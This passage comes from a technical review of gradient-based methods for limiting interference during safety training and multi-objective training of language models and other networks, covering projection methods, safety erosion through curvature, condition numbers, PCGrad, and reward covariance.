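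The projection recovered most of the lost ability but lost some safety in these runs. Weaker safety training would do the same, so the important comparison is with the averaged models. Averaging shrinks the weight change without altering its direction. OGPSA matched or beat the averaged models on every general test in the table and was much safer, so the direction of the change matters as well as its size. Two random directions in a space with billions of dimensions would hardly overlap with the safety gradient. For the two directions OGPSA removes to matter this much, their overlap with that gradient must be far above chance or must recur step after step.

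The paper's summary figure overstates the benefit. It averages each score's percentage change from the original model, which gives SimpleQA enormous weight because its scores are tiny. For Llama after SFT followed by DPO, OGPSA raised this average gain from 19.7% to 33.0%. SimpleQA's rise from 0.28 to 3.28 alone adds 15.8 points, more than the whole 13.3-point difference. The improvement in instruction following is better evidence of a benefit.

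Which abilities the model keeps depends on the reference data. In Qwen's DPO runs, protecting only the helpfulness direction gave a SimpleQA score of 1.9, while protecting only the truthfulness direction gave 3.2. Gradient projection memory, which protects the inputs of earlier tasks, did almost as well as OGPSA on most tests with SFT but scored only 1.1 on SimpleQA.

One result does not fit the explanation. When Qwen was trained with DPO, the projection raised its StrongReject score from 63.6 to 72.6. Removing part of the safety gradient should make the safety loss fall more slowly, at least to first order, so the projection must also affect training in some other way.

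### Blocking the inputs of general tasks

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, protect inputs instead of gradients. Their method, NSPO, passes 1,000 examples of common-sense questions, mathematics and code through the original model and collects the inputs to each layer as the columns of a matrix $K$. The eigenvectors of $KK^{\top}$ with eigenvalues below 0.0005 are directions that these inputs hardly use. If the columns of $\hat U$ are those eigenvectors, every safety gradient $G$ becomes

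$$G\,\hat U \hat U^{\top}.$$

The layer's response to the 1,000 examples then stays almost the same, as in gradient projection memory. Unlike OGPSA, this also limits second-order damage to performance on those examples, because the network's output for them barely changes. The guarantee again assumes plain gradient descent.

Niu and colleagues applied the projection to GRPO, with rewards from a model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe. The table compares the resulting Llama-3-8B model with the original and with one trained by DPO on the same dataset's safety labels. The first two columns give the share of harmful requests that received a harmful answer.

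| Model | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.5% | 34.2% | 63.8% | 75.4% | 27.6% |
| DPO on safety labels | 5.7% | 14.8% | 57.8% | 62.6% | 22.9% |
| NSPO | 0.2% | 16.8% | 63.6% | 76.4% | 27.1% |

Comparing NSPO with the DPO model does not isolate the effect of the projection, because their whole training methods differ. To isolate it, Niu and colleagues compared NSPO with two versions of GRPO. Without the projection or any penalty for moving away from the original model, GRPO reached strong safety but lost a good deal of general ability. With the usual penalty, it kept its general ability but was less safe. NSPO did well on both safety and general ability.

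The case is weaker for Qwen2.5-7B. NSPO reduced its harmful answers on HarmBench from 13.8% to 0.5%, and its GSM8K score was 82.0%, compared with 81.7% originally. But DPO on the safety labels lowered Qwen's GSM8K score by only one point, compared with 13 for Llama, so there may have been little damage to prevent. Raising the eigenvalue cutoff a hundredfold, which lets more directions change, also made almost no difference to Qwen's general scores. Protecting only code inputs gave 83.2% on GSM8K, about the same as the 82.9% from protecting only mathematics inputs, so either the general tasks share most of their input directions or Qwen needed little protection.

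### Are safety updates already orthogonal?

Mou and colleagues argue that safety training with LoRA naturally avoids the directions that matter to other abilities, which would make both projections unnecessary. For each weight matrix, they compared the eight leading input directions of the weight change with those of the original matrix, and recorded the largest cosine between a direction from one set and a direction from the other. In the matrices with the greatest overlap, this cosine was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and generally above 0.4 for full training.

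The LoRA figure is close to chance. In a layer with 4,096 inputs, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.016, and the largest of the thousands of cosines across all layers would be about 0.06. The figure for full training is far above this level. How close safety updates are to orthogonal therefore depends heavily on the training method.

Even for LoRA, the measurement covers only eight of the original matrix's thousands of input directions. The inputs of general tasks also have components along the other directions, so an update that avoids all eight can still affect how the model processes those inputs. Mou and colleagues' proof that the two transformations do not interfere requires the update to be perpendicular to every direction that the original matrix uses. Shuttleworth and colleagues' "intruder dimensions" were also nearly perpendicular to the pretrained weights'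 singular directions, but they still caused forgetting.

Mou and colleagues addressed the question more directly by comparing hidden states. LoRA training with refusals changed the model's hidden states less than full training did on harmless prompts, but more on jailbreaks. They also trained LoRA adapters on finance and on code, and both overlapped more with the original directions and did more damage than the safety adapter. Three adapters are too few to establish a relationship between overlap and damage.

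### Erosion of safety through curvature

Conversely, ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that this can happen even if the fine-tuning gradient initially has no component in the directions that safety depends on.

Let $g$ be the fine-tuning gradient at the start and $H$ the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss. If the weights follow the gradient continuously for a time $t$, they move by

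$$-t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,Hg + \dots$$

The first term may have no component in the safety directions. But $Hg$, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move, can point into those directions, and movement along them then grows as $t^2$. If the model starts at a minimum of its safety loss, the damage is proportional to the square of this movement, so it grows as $t^4$.

An example with two weights, $x$ and $y$, shows this. Both weights start at zero, the fine-tuning loss is $-x + 0.1xy$, and the safety loss is $50y^2$. The fine-tuning gradient is initially $(-1, 0)$, so it has no component along $y$. But as $x$ increases, the term $0.1xy$ starts to push $y$ downwards. After fine-tuning for time $t$, $x$ is about $t$ and $y$ is about $-0.05t^2$, so the safety loss is about $0.125t^4$, which rises 10,000-fold between $t = 0.1$ and $t = 1$.

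Measuring the gradient only at the start would reveal none of this damage. At $t = 1$, the gradient's component along $y$ is about a tenth of its length, so repeated measurements would detect the drift. We can therefore infer little about the rest of the run from a cosine of zero between two objectives at one checkpoint.

Springer and colleagues also say that projection methods only delay the problem. Their theorem does not prove this, because it describes training without a projection. In the example, removing the $y$ component at every step keeps $y$ at zero, even though the protected direction was chosen at the start. A fixed projection fails only if the sensitive directions rotate.

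Results from the two projection methods suggest that whether the protected directions need to be recomputed during training depends on whether they come from gradients or from layer inputs. In Qwen's DPO run, Sun and colleagues got a SimpleQA score of 3.4 when they recomputed the reference gradients every five steps. When they never recomputed them, the score was 1.5, about the same as with no projection. Niu and colleagues computed their protected inputs only once, and the protection lasted. A gradient can change direction quickly as the weights change, whereas a layer's inputs stay the same if the layers below it keep responding to the same examples in the same way.

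Springer and colleagues' experiments support only part of the theory. They fine-tuned models on various datasets and scored the harmfulness of their answers from 1 to 5. After full fine-tuning on a small set of school mathematics problems, the score rose from 1.24 to 3.42 in Qwen3-1.7B, but only from 1.11 to 1.38 in Llama-3.2-3B. With LoRA, the Llama model's score did not rise (1.10), so fine-tuning does not always erode safety.

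They also calculated how much each finished weight change overlapped with directions of high curvature for safety. In full fine-tuning, this overlap mostly separated the datasets that damaged safety from those that did not, but in LoRA it had no clear relationship with the damage. Because the score is calculated from the finished change, it cannot show whether the overlap came from gradual drift or was there at the first step. They did not measure $Hg$, which takes a great deal of computation for large models, or test whether damage grows as the fourth power of time.

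### Narrowness without shared directions

The comparison between LoRA and full training comes closest to testing whether narrowness itself is harmful. Mou and colleagues mostly used adapters of rank 8, so each weight change had at most eight modes, and in most layers it was larger than the change from full training. Yet in Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA did far less damage to other capabilities and gave nearly the same resistance to jailbreaks. This is evidence against the idea that a large, narrow change is harmful whatever its direction. The learning rates differed tenfold, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of rank, but it shows that a narrow change can make a model much safer with little harm to its other capabilities.

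The single-example repair differs in that its leading modes do affect ordinary requests, as the refusals at larger $\alpha$ show. It avoids damage mainly because it moves the weights only a short distance. A safety gradient can be called "low-rank" both when ordinary inputs hardly use its modes and when they do use them but the weights have not yet moved far enough to matter.

None of these studies measured the spectrum, the overlap and the damage in the same training run. Researchers could use the linear model of a single layer to test whether safety training's main directions overlap with ordinary use more than chance would predict. They would calculate the second-order damage that a safety gradient would do through the inputs that harmless requests produce, then repeat the calculation with the gradient's input directions randomly rotated and compare the results.

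## What do the gradients of several objectives show when analysed together?

Many networks train on several objectives at once, and at each step every objective has its own gradient over the shared weights. Let $S$ be the matrix whose rows are these gradients. Its singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues of $SS^{\top}$, whose entries are the gradients' inner products. For ten objectives, $SS^{\top}$ is only a 10 × 10 matrix, so finding the singular values takes little compute once the gradients are available.

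### Agreement and conflict give the same spectrum

Suppose two gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$ have length 1 and cosine $c$. Then

$$SS^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & c \\ c & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvectors are $(1, 1)$, with eigenvalue $1+c$, and $(1, -1)$, with eigenvalue $1-c$. The singular values of the stack are therefore $\sqrt{1+c}$ and $\sqrt{1-c}$. The first corresponds to the direction $g_1 + g_2$ in weight space, and a small step against that direction lowers both losses. The second corresponds to $g_1 - g_2$, and a small step along that direction lowers one loss and raises the other.

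| Cosine | Singular values, largest first | Length of $g_1 + g_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41, 0 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 1.26, 0.63 | 1.79 |
| 0 | 1, 1 | 1.41 |
| −0.6 | 1.26, 0.63 | 0.89 |
| −1 | 1.41, 0 | 0 |

When the gradients of two objectives are stacked into a matrix, its spectrum is the same whether the gradients agree perfectly or conflict directly. In the first case one step serves both objectives, while in the second the gradients cancel completely. A report of the spectrum therefore also needs to include the sign of the cosine between the gradients.

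With three objectives, the spectrum depends partly on the signs of the cosines. Three unit gradients with pairwise cosines of 0.5 give eigenvalues of 2, 0.5 and 0.5. If all the cosines are −0.5, the eigenvalues are 1.5, 1.5 and 0, because the gradients lie in a plane at 120° to one another and add up to zero. But reversing any one gradient leaves the spectrum unchanged, so cosines of 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5 give the same eigenvalues as three cosines of 0.5.

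### The condition number

Senushkin, Patakin and colleagues (2023), in *Independent Component Alignment for Multi-Task Learning*, summarise the stack of gradients by its condition number, the largest singular value divided by the smallest. They use it to detect conflict and dominance, where one gradient is much longer than the others. The condition number is 1 only if all the gradients are perpendicular and equally long. It is infinite if one gradient is a linear combination of the others.

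For two gradients of equal length with cosine $c$, the condition number is $\sqrt{(1+|c|)/(1-|c|)}$. For two perpendicular gradients, it is the ratio of their lengths. A value of 5 can therefore mean a cosine of 0.92, a cosine of −0.92, or perpendicular gradients with one five times as long as the other. Even in the last case, the short gradient may belong to an objective that training has neglected or one that the network has already learned.

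Senushkin and colleagues tracked the condition number while a network learned three tasks on Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs. Models tended to do better when this number stayed at 10 or below. The gradients were almost perpendicular throughout, so in this experiment the condition number measured dominance and gave very little information about conflict.

The proposed remedy, Aligned-MTL, lowers every singular value of the stacked gradient matrix to the smallest one before combining the gradients. On Cityscapes, it matched the performance of separate networks for each task, while simply averaging the losses did 14.3% worse. Uncertainty weighting, which only rescales the losses, did just 1.5% worse than the separate networks, so most of the gap came from the scale of the losses.

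The two-gradient example also shows that Aligned-MTL does little about conflict between objectives. When the gradients have equal lengths and weights, their sum lies along a single mode, so changing the singular values cannot affect its direction. The combined step is unchanged at a cosine of −0.8 but shrinks to a third of its length at 0.8, which slows learning where the objectives agree.

Later work has used the condition number in milder ways. *AutoScale* (2025) keeps the gradients' directions and looks for task weights that minimise the condition number. For two objectives, those weights make the gradients equally long. In *Towards Stable Training of Parallel Continual Learning*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2024) tracked the condition number on CIFAR-10 as a second task joined the first partway through training. It fluctuated severely, as did the cosine and the similarity of the gradients'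 lengths. They warn that forcing the condition number to 1 puts all the gradients on the same scale and may stifle learning, so their method only penalises high values.

### Gradient surgery

The idea that conflicting gradients hold back training owes much to Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*. When two gradients have a negative cosine, their method, PCGrad, removes the conflicting part of each:

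$$g_1 \;\leftarrow\; g_1 - \frac{g_1\cdot g_2}{\|g_2\|^2}\,g_2,$$

and likewise for $g_2$, using the original $g_1$. Gradients that do not conflict stay as they are.

If two losses have gradients $g_1 = (4, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-1, 1)$, the sum of the gradients is $(3, 1)$. Its inner product with $g_2$ is −2, so an ordinary gradient descent step raises the second loss. PCGrad changes the gradients to $(2, 2)$ and $(0, 1)$. Their sum, $(2, 3)$, has inner products of 8 with $g_1$ and 1 with $g_2$, so a small step lowers both losses. However, the total loss falls more slowly, by 2.5 per unit of distance instead of 3.2.

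The 2020 paper attributes harm to a combination of three conditions: conflict between the gradients, a large difference in their lengths, and high curvature. The shorter gradient then contributes little to the step, and the curvature makes the step worse for both objectives than the first-order terms predict. The paper does not claim that conflict is harmful by itself, since the average gradient still gives a descent direction for the average loss.

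A theorem in the paper gives conditions under which one PCGrad step reaches a total loss at least as low as an ordinary step. One condition is that the learning rate is at least $2/(\ell - \xi L)$, where $\ell$ and $L$ are lower and upper bounds on the curvature and $\xi$ depends on the two gradients. This threshold is never less than $2/\ell$, and in the quadratic approximation an ordinary step with a learning rate that high does not lower the total loss. The theorem therefore covers cases where the ordinary step is too long, and a lower learning rate might also help in those cases.

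### Different wordings of the same prompt

Language models often answer differently when the wording of a prompt changes. One way to reduce this is to train on several templates, which phrase the same instruction differently. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) treated each template as an objective and computed one gradient per template on the same examples. The table gives averages over training for two Llama models.

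| Measure | 1B model, all weights trained | 8B model, LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine between templates | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Lowest cosine of any pair | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Weights on which at least two templates disagree in sign | 57% | 63% |
| Length lost by averaging ("cancellation") | 19.7% | 17.5% |
| Effective rank, from the squares | about 3 | about 3 |

Every pair of template gradients has a positive cosine, so a small step along their average lowers the loss for every template. By that test, the templates help one another, although Sadrieh concludes that they pull the model in several competing directions.

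The other three measures mostly follow from the mean cosine. If five gradients of equal length all have a cosine of 0.54 with one another, their effective rank is 3.2 and their average is 20% shorter than each gradient. The sign disagreements are also unsurprising. If the gradients' entries behaved like normal variables with a correlation of 0.5, the gradients would have mixed signs on 60% of the weights with four templates and on 67% with five.

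Sadrieh also tested two merging methods that choose a sign for each weight and average only the gradients that agree with it. These methods roughly halved the variation in each example's score across templates in two small models with all weights trained, but they had no advantage in two 8B models trained with LoRA. The table's measures are nearly the same for both kinds of training, so they do not predict where merging helps. Sadrieh suggests that merging fails under LoRA because the adapters do not share a coordinate system.

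### Interference between alignment objectives

Developers usually want a language model's answers to be correct and also short, clear or safe. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) trained models with reinforcement learning on rewards for accuracy, clarity and conciseness. They compared their own method of combining the objectives with nine existing ones. They counted a run as showing interference if one objective fell clearly below its peak while another improved.

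On MATH-500, 19 of 30 runs showed interference, and accuracy suffered in all 19. All but one of those 19 runs used Qwen2.5 models, while a Qwen3 model mostly improved on all three objectives. To check that joint training was responsible, Lu and Jiang trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on each reward separately. Accuracy ended at 53.5% when it was the only objective and at 35.9% with all three.

The cosines between the objectives' gradients were mostly zero or positive in all three models examined, and they drifted towards zero during training, so gradient conflict did not predict the fall in accuracy. If the gradients were also equal in length, the condition number of the stacked gradients would approach its ideal value of 1 even as accuracy fell.

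The conciseness reward suggests how this can happen. An answer earns the reward if it is shorter than the average of all training answers so far, so the target falls as answers shrink. Answers averaged 113 tokens at the end of joint training, compared with 505 when accuracy was the only objective. Shortening a rambling answer need not reduce accuracy, so the gradients may not conflict at first. Accuracy suffers later, when answers become too short to work out the problem.

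Lu and Jiang propose monitoring rewards instead of gradients. Suppose a training step multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor proportional to $e^{\eta s}$, where $s$ is the answer's combined score. The expected reward for objective $m$ then changes by approximately

$$\eta\,\operatorname{Cov}(r_m, s),$$

where the covariance is over the model's answers to one prompt. For example, a model might give two answers equally often, a long correct one that earns only the accuracy reward and a short wrong one that earns the other two. With equal weights, the combined scores are 1/3 and 2/3. The covariance of accuracy with the score is −1/12, so training makes the wrong answer more likely.

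This test had mixed success. On an instruction-following dataset, the reward for helpfulness had a negative covariance on 42% of prompts, and helpfulness did decline. But on MATH-500, accuracy had a negative covariance on fewer than 1% of prompts and still fell from 50% to 36%. Lu and Jiang attribute such failures to the formula covering only a single small step. Another likely reason is that the formula treats each prompt separately, as if training on one prompt didn't change the answers to others. In a network with shared weights, those side effects may cause much of the interference.

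The COVER method raises an objective's weight when its covariance falls below a target. At its highest setting, final accuracy rose from 35.8% to 43.5%, but accuracy's share of the total weight also grew from a third to 74%, and the answers were longer. No run on MATH-500 kept that share at 74% from the start, so the gain may come more from favouring accuracy than from the timing of the weight changes.

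### A remedy that failed

Lu and Jiang also tried spectral decoupling, a remedy for "gradient starvation", in which one dominant feature captures the gradient and leaves little for the others. The method adds a penalty on the squared size of the logits. Despite its name, it does not directly change the gradient's singular values.

At every strength tested, the penalty reduced accuracy to zero and made the predictions uniform over the vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. The same happened when accuracy was the only objective, so competition between objectives was not the cause.

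The penalty strengths were probably far too high. The penalty sums over the whole vocabulary, and even the lowest strength gave an initial gradient norm of 1,072, compared with 0.43 for accuracy training without the penalty. The optimizer then scaled each gradient down to norm 1, which left almost none of the reward signal. The experiment rules out these settings, but it does not show whether gradient starvation contributes to the interference.

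### Conflicts that do no harm

In *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale*, Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2023) counted gradient conflicts while training networks to predict 40 attributes of celebrity photographs by minimising the average loss. Models with very many conflicts early in training tended to perform poorly. Towards the end of training, conflicts often became more common while the loss kept falling, but this did not make the final models worse.

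Conflicts are expected late in training, because the gradients of two losses must cancel at a minimum of their average, so their cosine is −1 unless both are zero. With $k$ gradients of equal length, the average pairwise cosine at the minimum is $-1/(k-1)$. A rise in conflict can therefore mean that training is nearly finished. Noise also produces conflicts, because two gradients that are mostly noise have a negative cosine about half the time. Consistent with this, Royer and colleagues found that the learning rate and batch size affected the number of conflicts much more than network size did.

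Removing conflict between gradients brought no clear gain in accuracy on two datasets, which suggests that conflict may not be the main obstacle. On DomainNet, where one network classifies images in six styles, plain averaging reached 46.8% accuracy. PCGrad and two other methods that alter gradients reached 42.5–42.8%, and tuning fixed weights for the six styles gave 48.0%. The three gradient-altering methods were not designed for a single task in several styles, so this comparison may put them at a disadvantage. On the celebrity photographs, which suit them better, all the methods scored within about 0.1 points of one another.

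Negative cosines also occur between gradients of a single objective. *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) found no sign that gradients from different examples were better aligned than gradients from different tasks. A cosine between the gradients of two objectives therefore needs a baseline, such as the cosine between gradients from two batches for the same objective.

### Training loss and test performance

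Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024), in *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, separated two effects of joint training that studies of conflict often merge. Joint training can make a task's training examples harder to fit, or it can change how well the network handles new examples once it has fitted the training examples.

In one experiment, a network learned to classify half of Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images. Adding the other half as a second task improved its test accuracy, while adding the same images with scrambled labels reduced it. Both effects appeared while the training loss was still over a thousand times its final value. The networks already differed in test accuracy at the same training loss, so incomplete fitting of the training data cannot explain the difference.

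Across the experiments, more gradient conflict was associated with worse optimization of the training loss but had little or no correlation with test performance. Sharpness did not explain test performance either. In the clothing experiment, the helpful and harmful second tasks both made the loss less sharp than single-task training did.

This result is compatible with the first-order theory, which concerns the loss on the data that supplied the gradients. Conflict can cause interference on that data and still be a poor guide to whether two tasks should share a network. The result also helps explain why 2022 studies by Kurin and colleagues and by Xin and colleagues, both cited by Mueller and colleagues, found that specialised optimizers did not consistently beat plain averaging.

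### Objectives measured on different inputs

The best evidence for gradient comparisons comes from tasks that share their inputs. In *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning*, Zhang and Cheng (2026) trained networks to predict several properties of the same molecules. In a dataset of 27 types of drug side effect, the cosines between the tasks' gradients closely followed the correlations between the side effects ($r = 0.94$). The cosines also predicted whether training two tasks together would help ($r = 0.71$). Pairs with a cosine above 0.05 gained 2.3% on average, and pairs below 0.02 lost 1.8%.

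They then split the molecules so that the tasks had fewer in common. The correlation between cosines and side effects stayed above 0.65 when the tasks shared more than 40% of the molecules, but it dropped below 0.25 and was no longer statistically significant when they shared less than 30%. Most pairs of standard molecular datasets share far less than 30%.

The threshold is less sharp than it sounds. Zhang and Cheng calculate the true relationship between two side effects from the molecules that both tasks share, so this reference value also gets noisier as the overlap shrinks. They estimate that this noise accounts for half of the decline. They also state that gradients from separate molecules contain no information about how the tasks are related. That claim is too strong for a network with shared weights, because different inputs can still activate the same directions in a layer.

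Different inputs confound a test of whether two tasks are related in themselves, and they also confound a comparison of the spectra of two losses. A test of whether a step for one objective will damage another should use gradients from the data that each objective actually uses, because any difference between their inputs is then part of the interference.

### What the stack adds and what it hides

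The spectrum of a stack $S$ can reveal relationships among gradients that no single pair shows. For example, three gradients of equal length at 120° to one another have pairwise cosines of only −0.5, but they sum to zero, which gives the stack a zero singular value. The spectrum contains no more information than a full table of the gradients' lengths and pairwise cosines, because $SS^{\top}$ can be computed from that table. The leading mode also has a direction in weight space, which researchers can compare with later weight changes.

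Flattening the gradients from all layers into one vector hides differences between layers. If two objectives have a cosine of 0.5 in one layer and −0.5 in another, and the gradients are equally long in both layers, the combined cosine is 0. In Sadrieh's 8B model, the mean cosine between templates was 0.27 lower in the first layers than in the last.

Within a layer, the stack reduces the sum over pairs of modes to one inner product, so one strong shared mode and a hundred weak ones can give the same result. It can also fail to show shared inputs. Suppose two objectives have gradients $u_1v^{\top}$ and $u_2v^{\top}$, where $u_1$, $u_2$ and $v$ are unit vectors and $u_1$ is perpendicular to $u_2$. The flattened gradients are perpendicular and equally long, so the condition number is 1. But the steps share the input direction $v$, so second-order damage is still possible.

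Placing the two matrices one above the other without flattening them reveals the shared input direction:

$$\begin{pmatrix} u_1v^{\top} \\ u_2v^{\top} \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} u_1 \\ u_2 \end{pmatrix} v^{\top}.$$

This matrix has rank one, and its only nonzero singular value is $\sqrt2$. If the two objectives' input directions were perpendicular, it would have two singular values of 1. Placing the matrices side by side tests for shared output directions in the same way.
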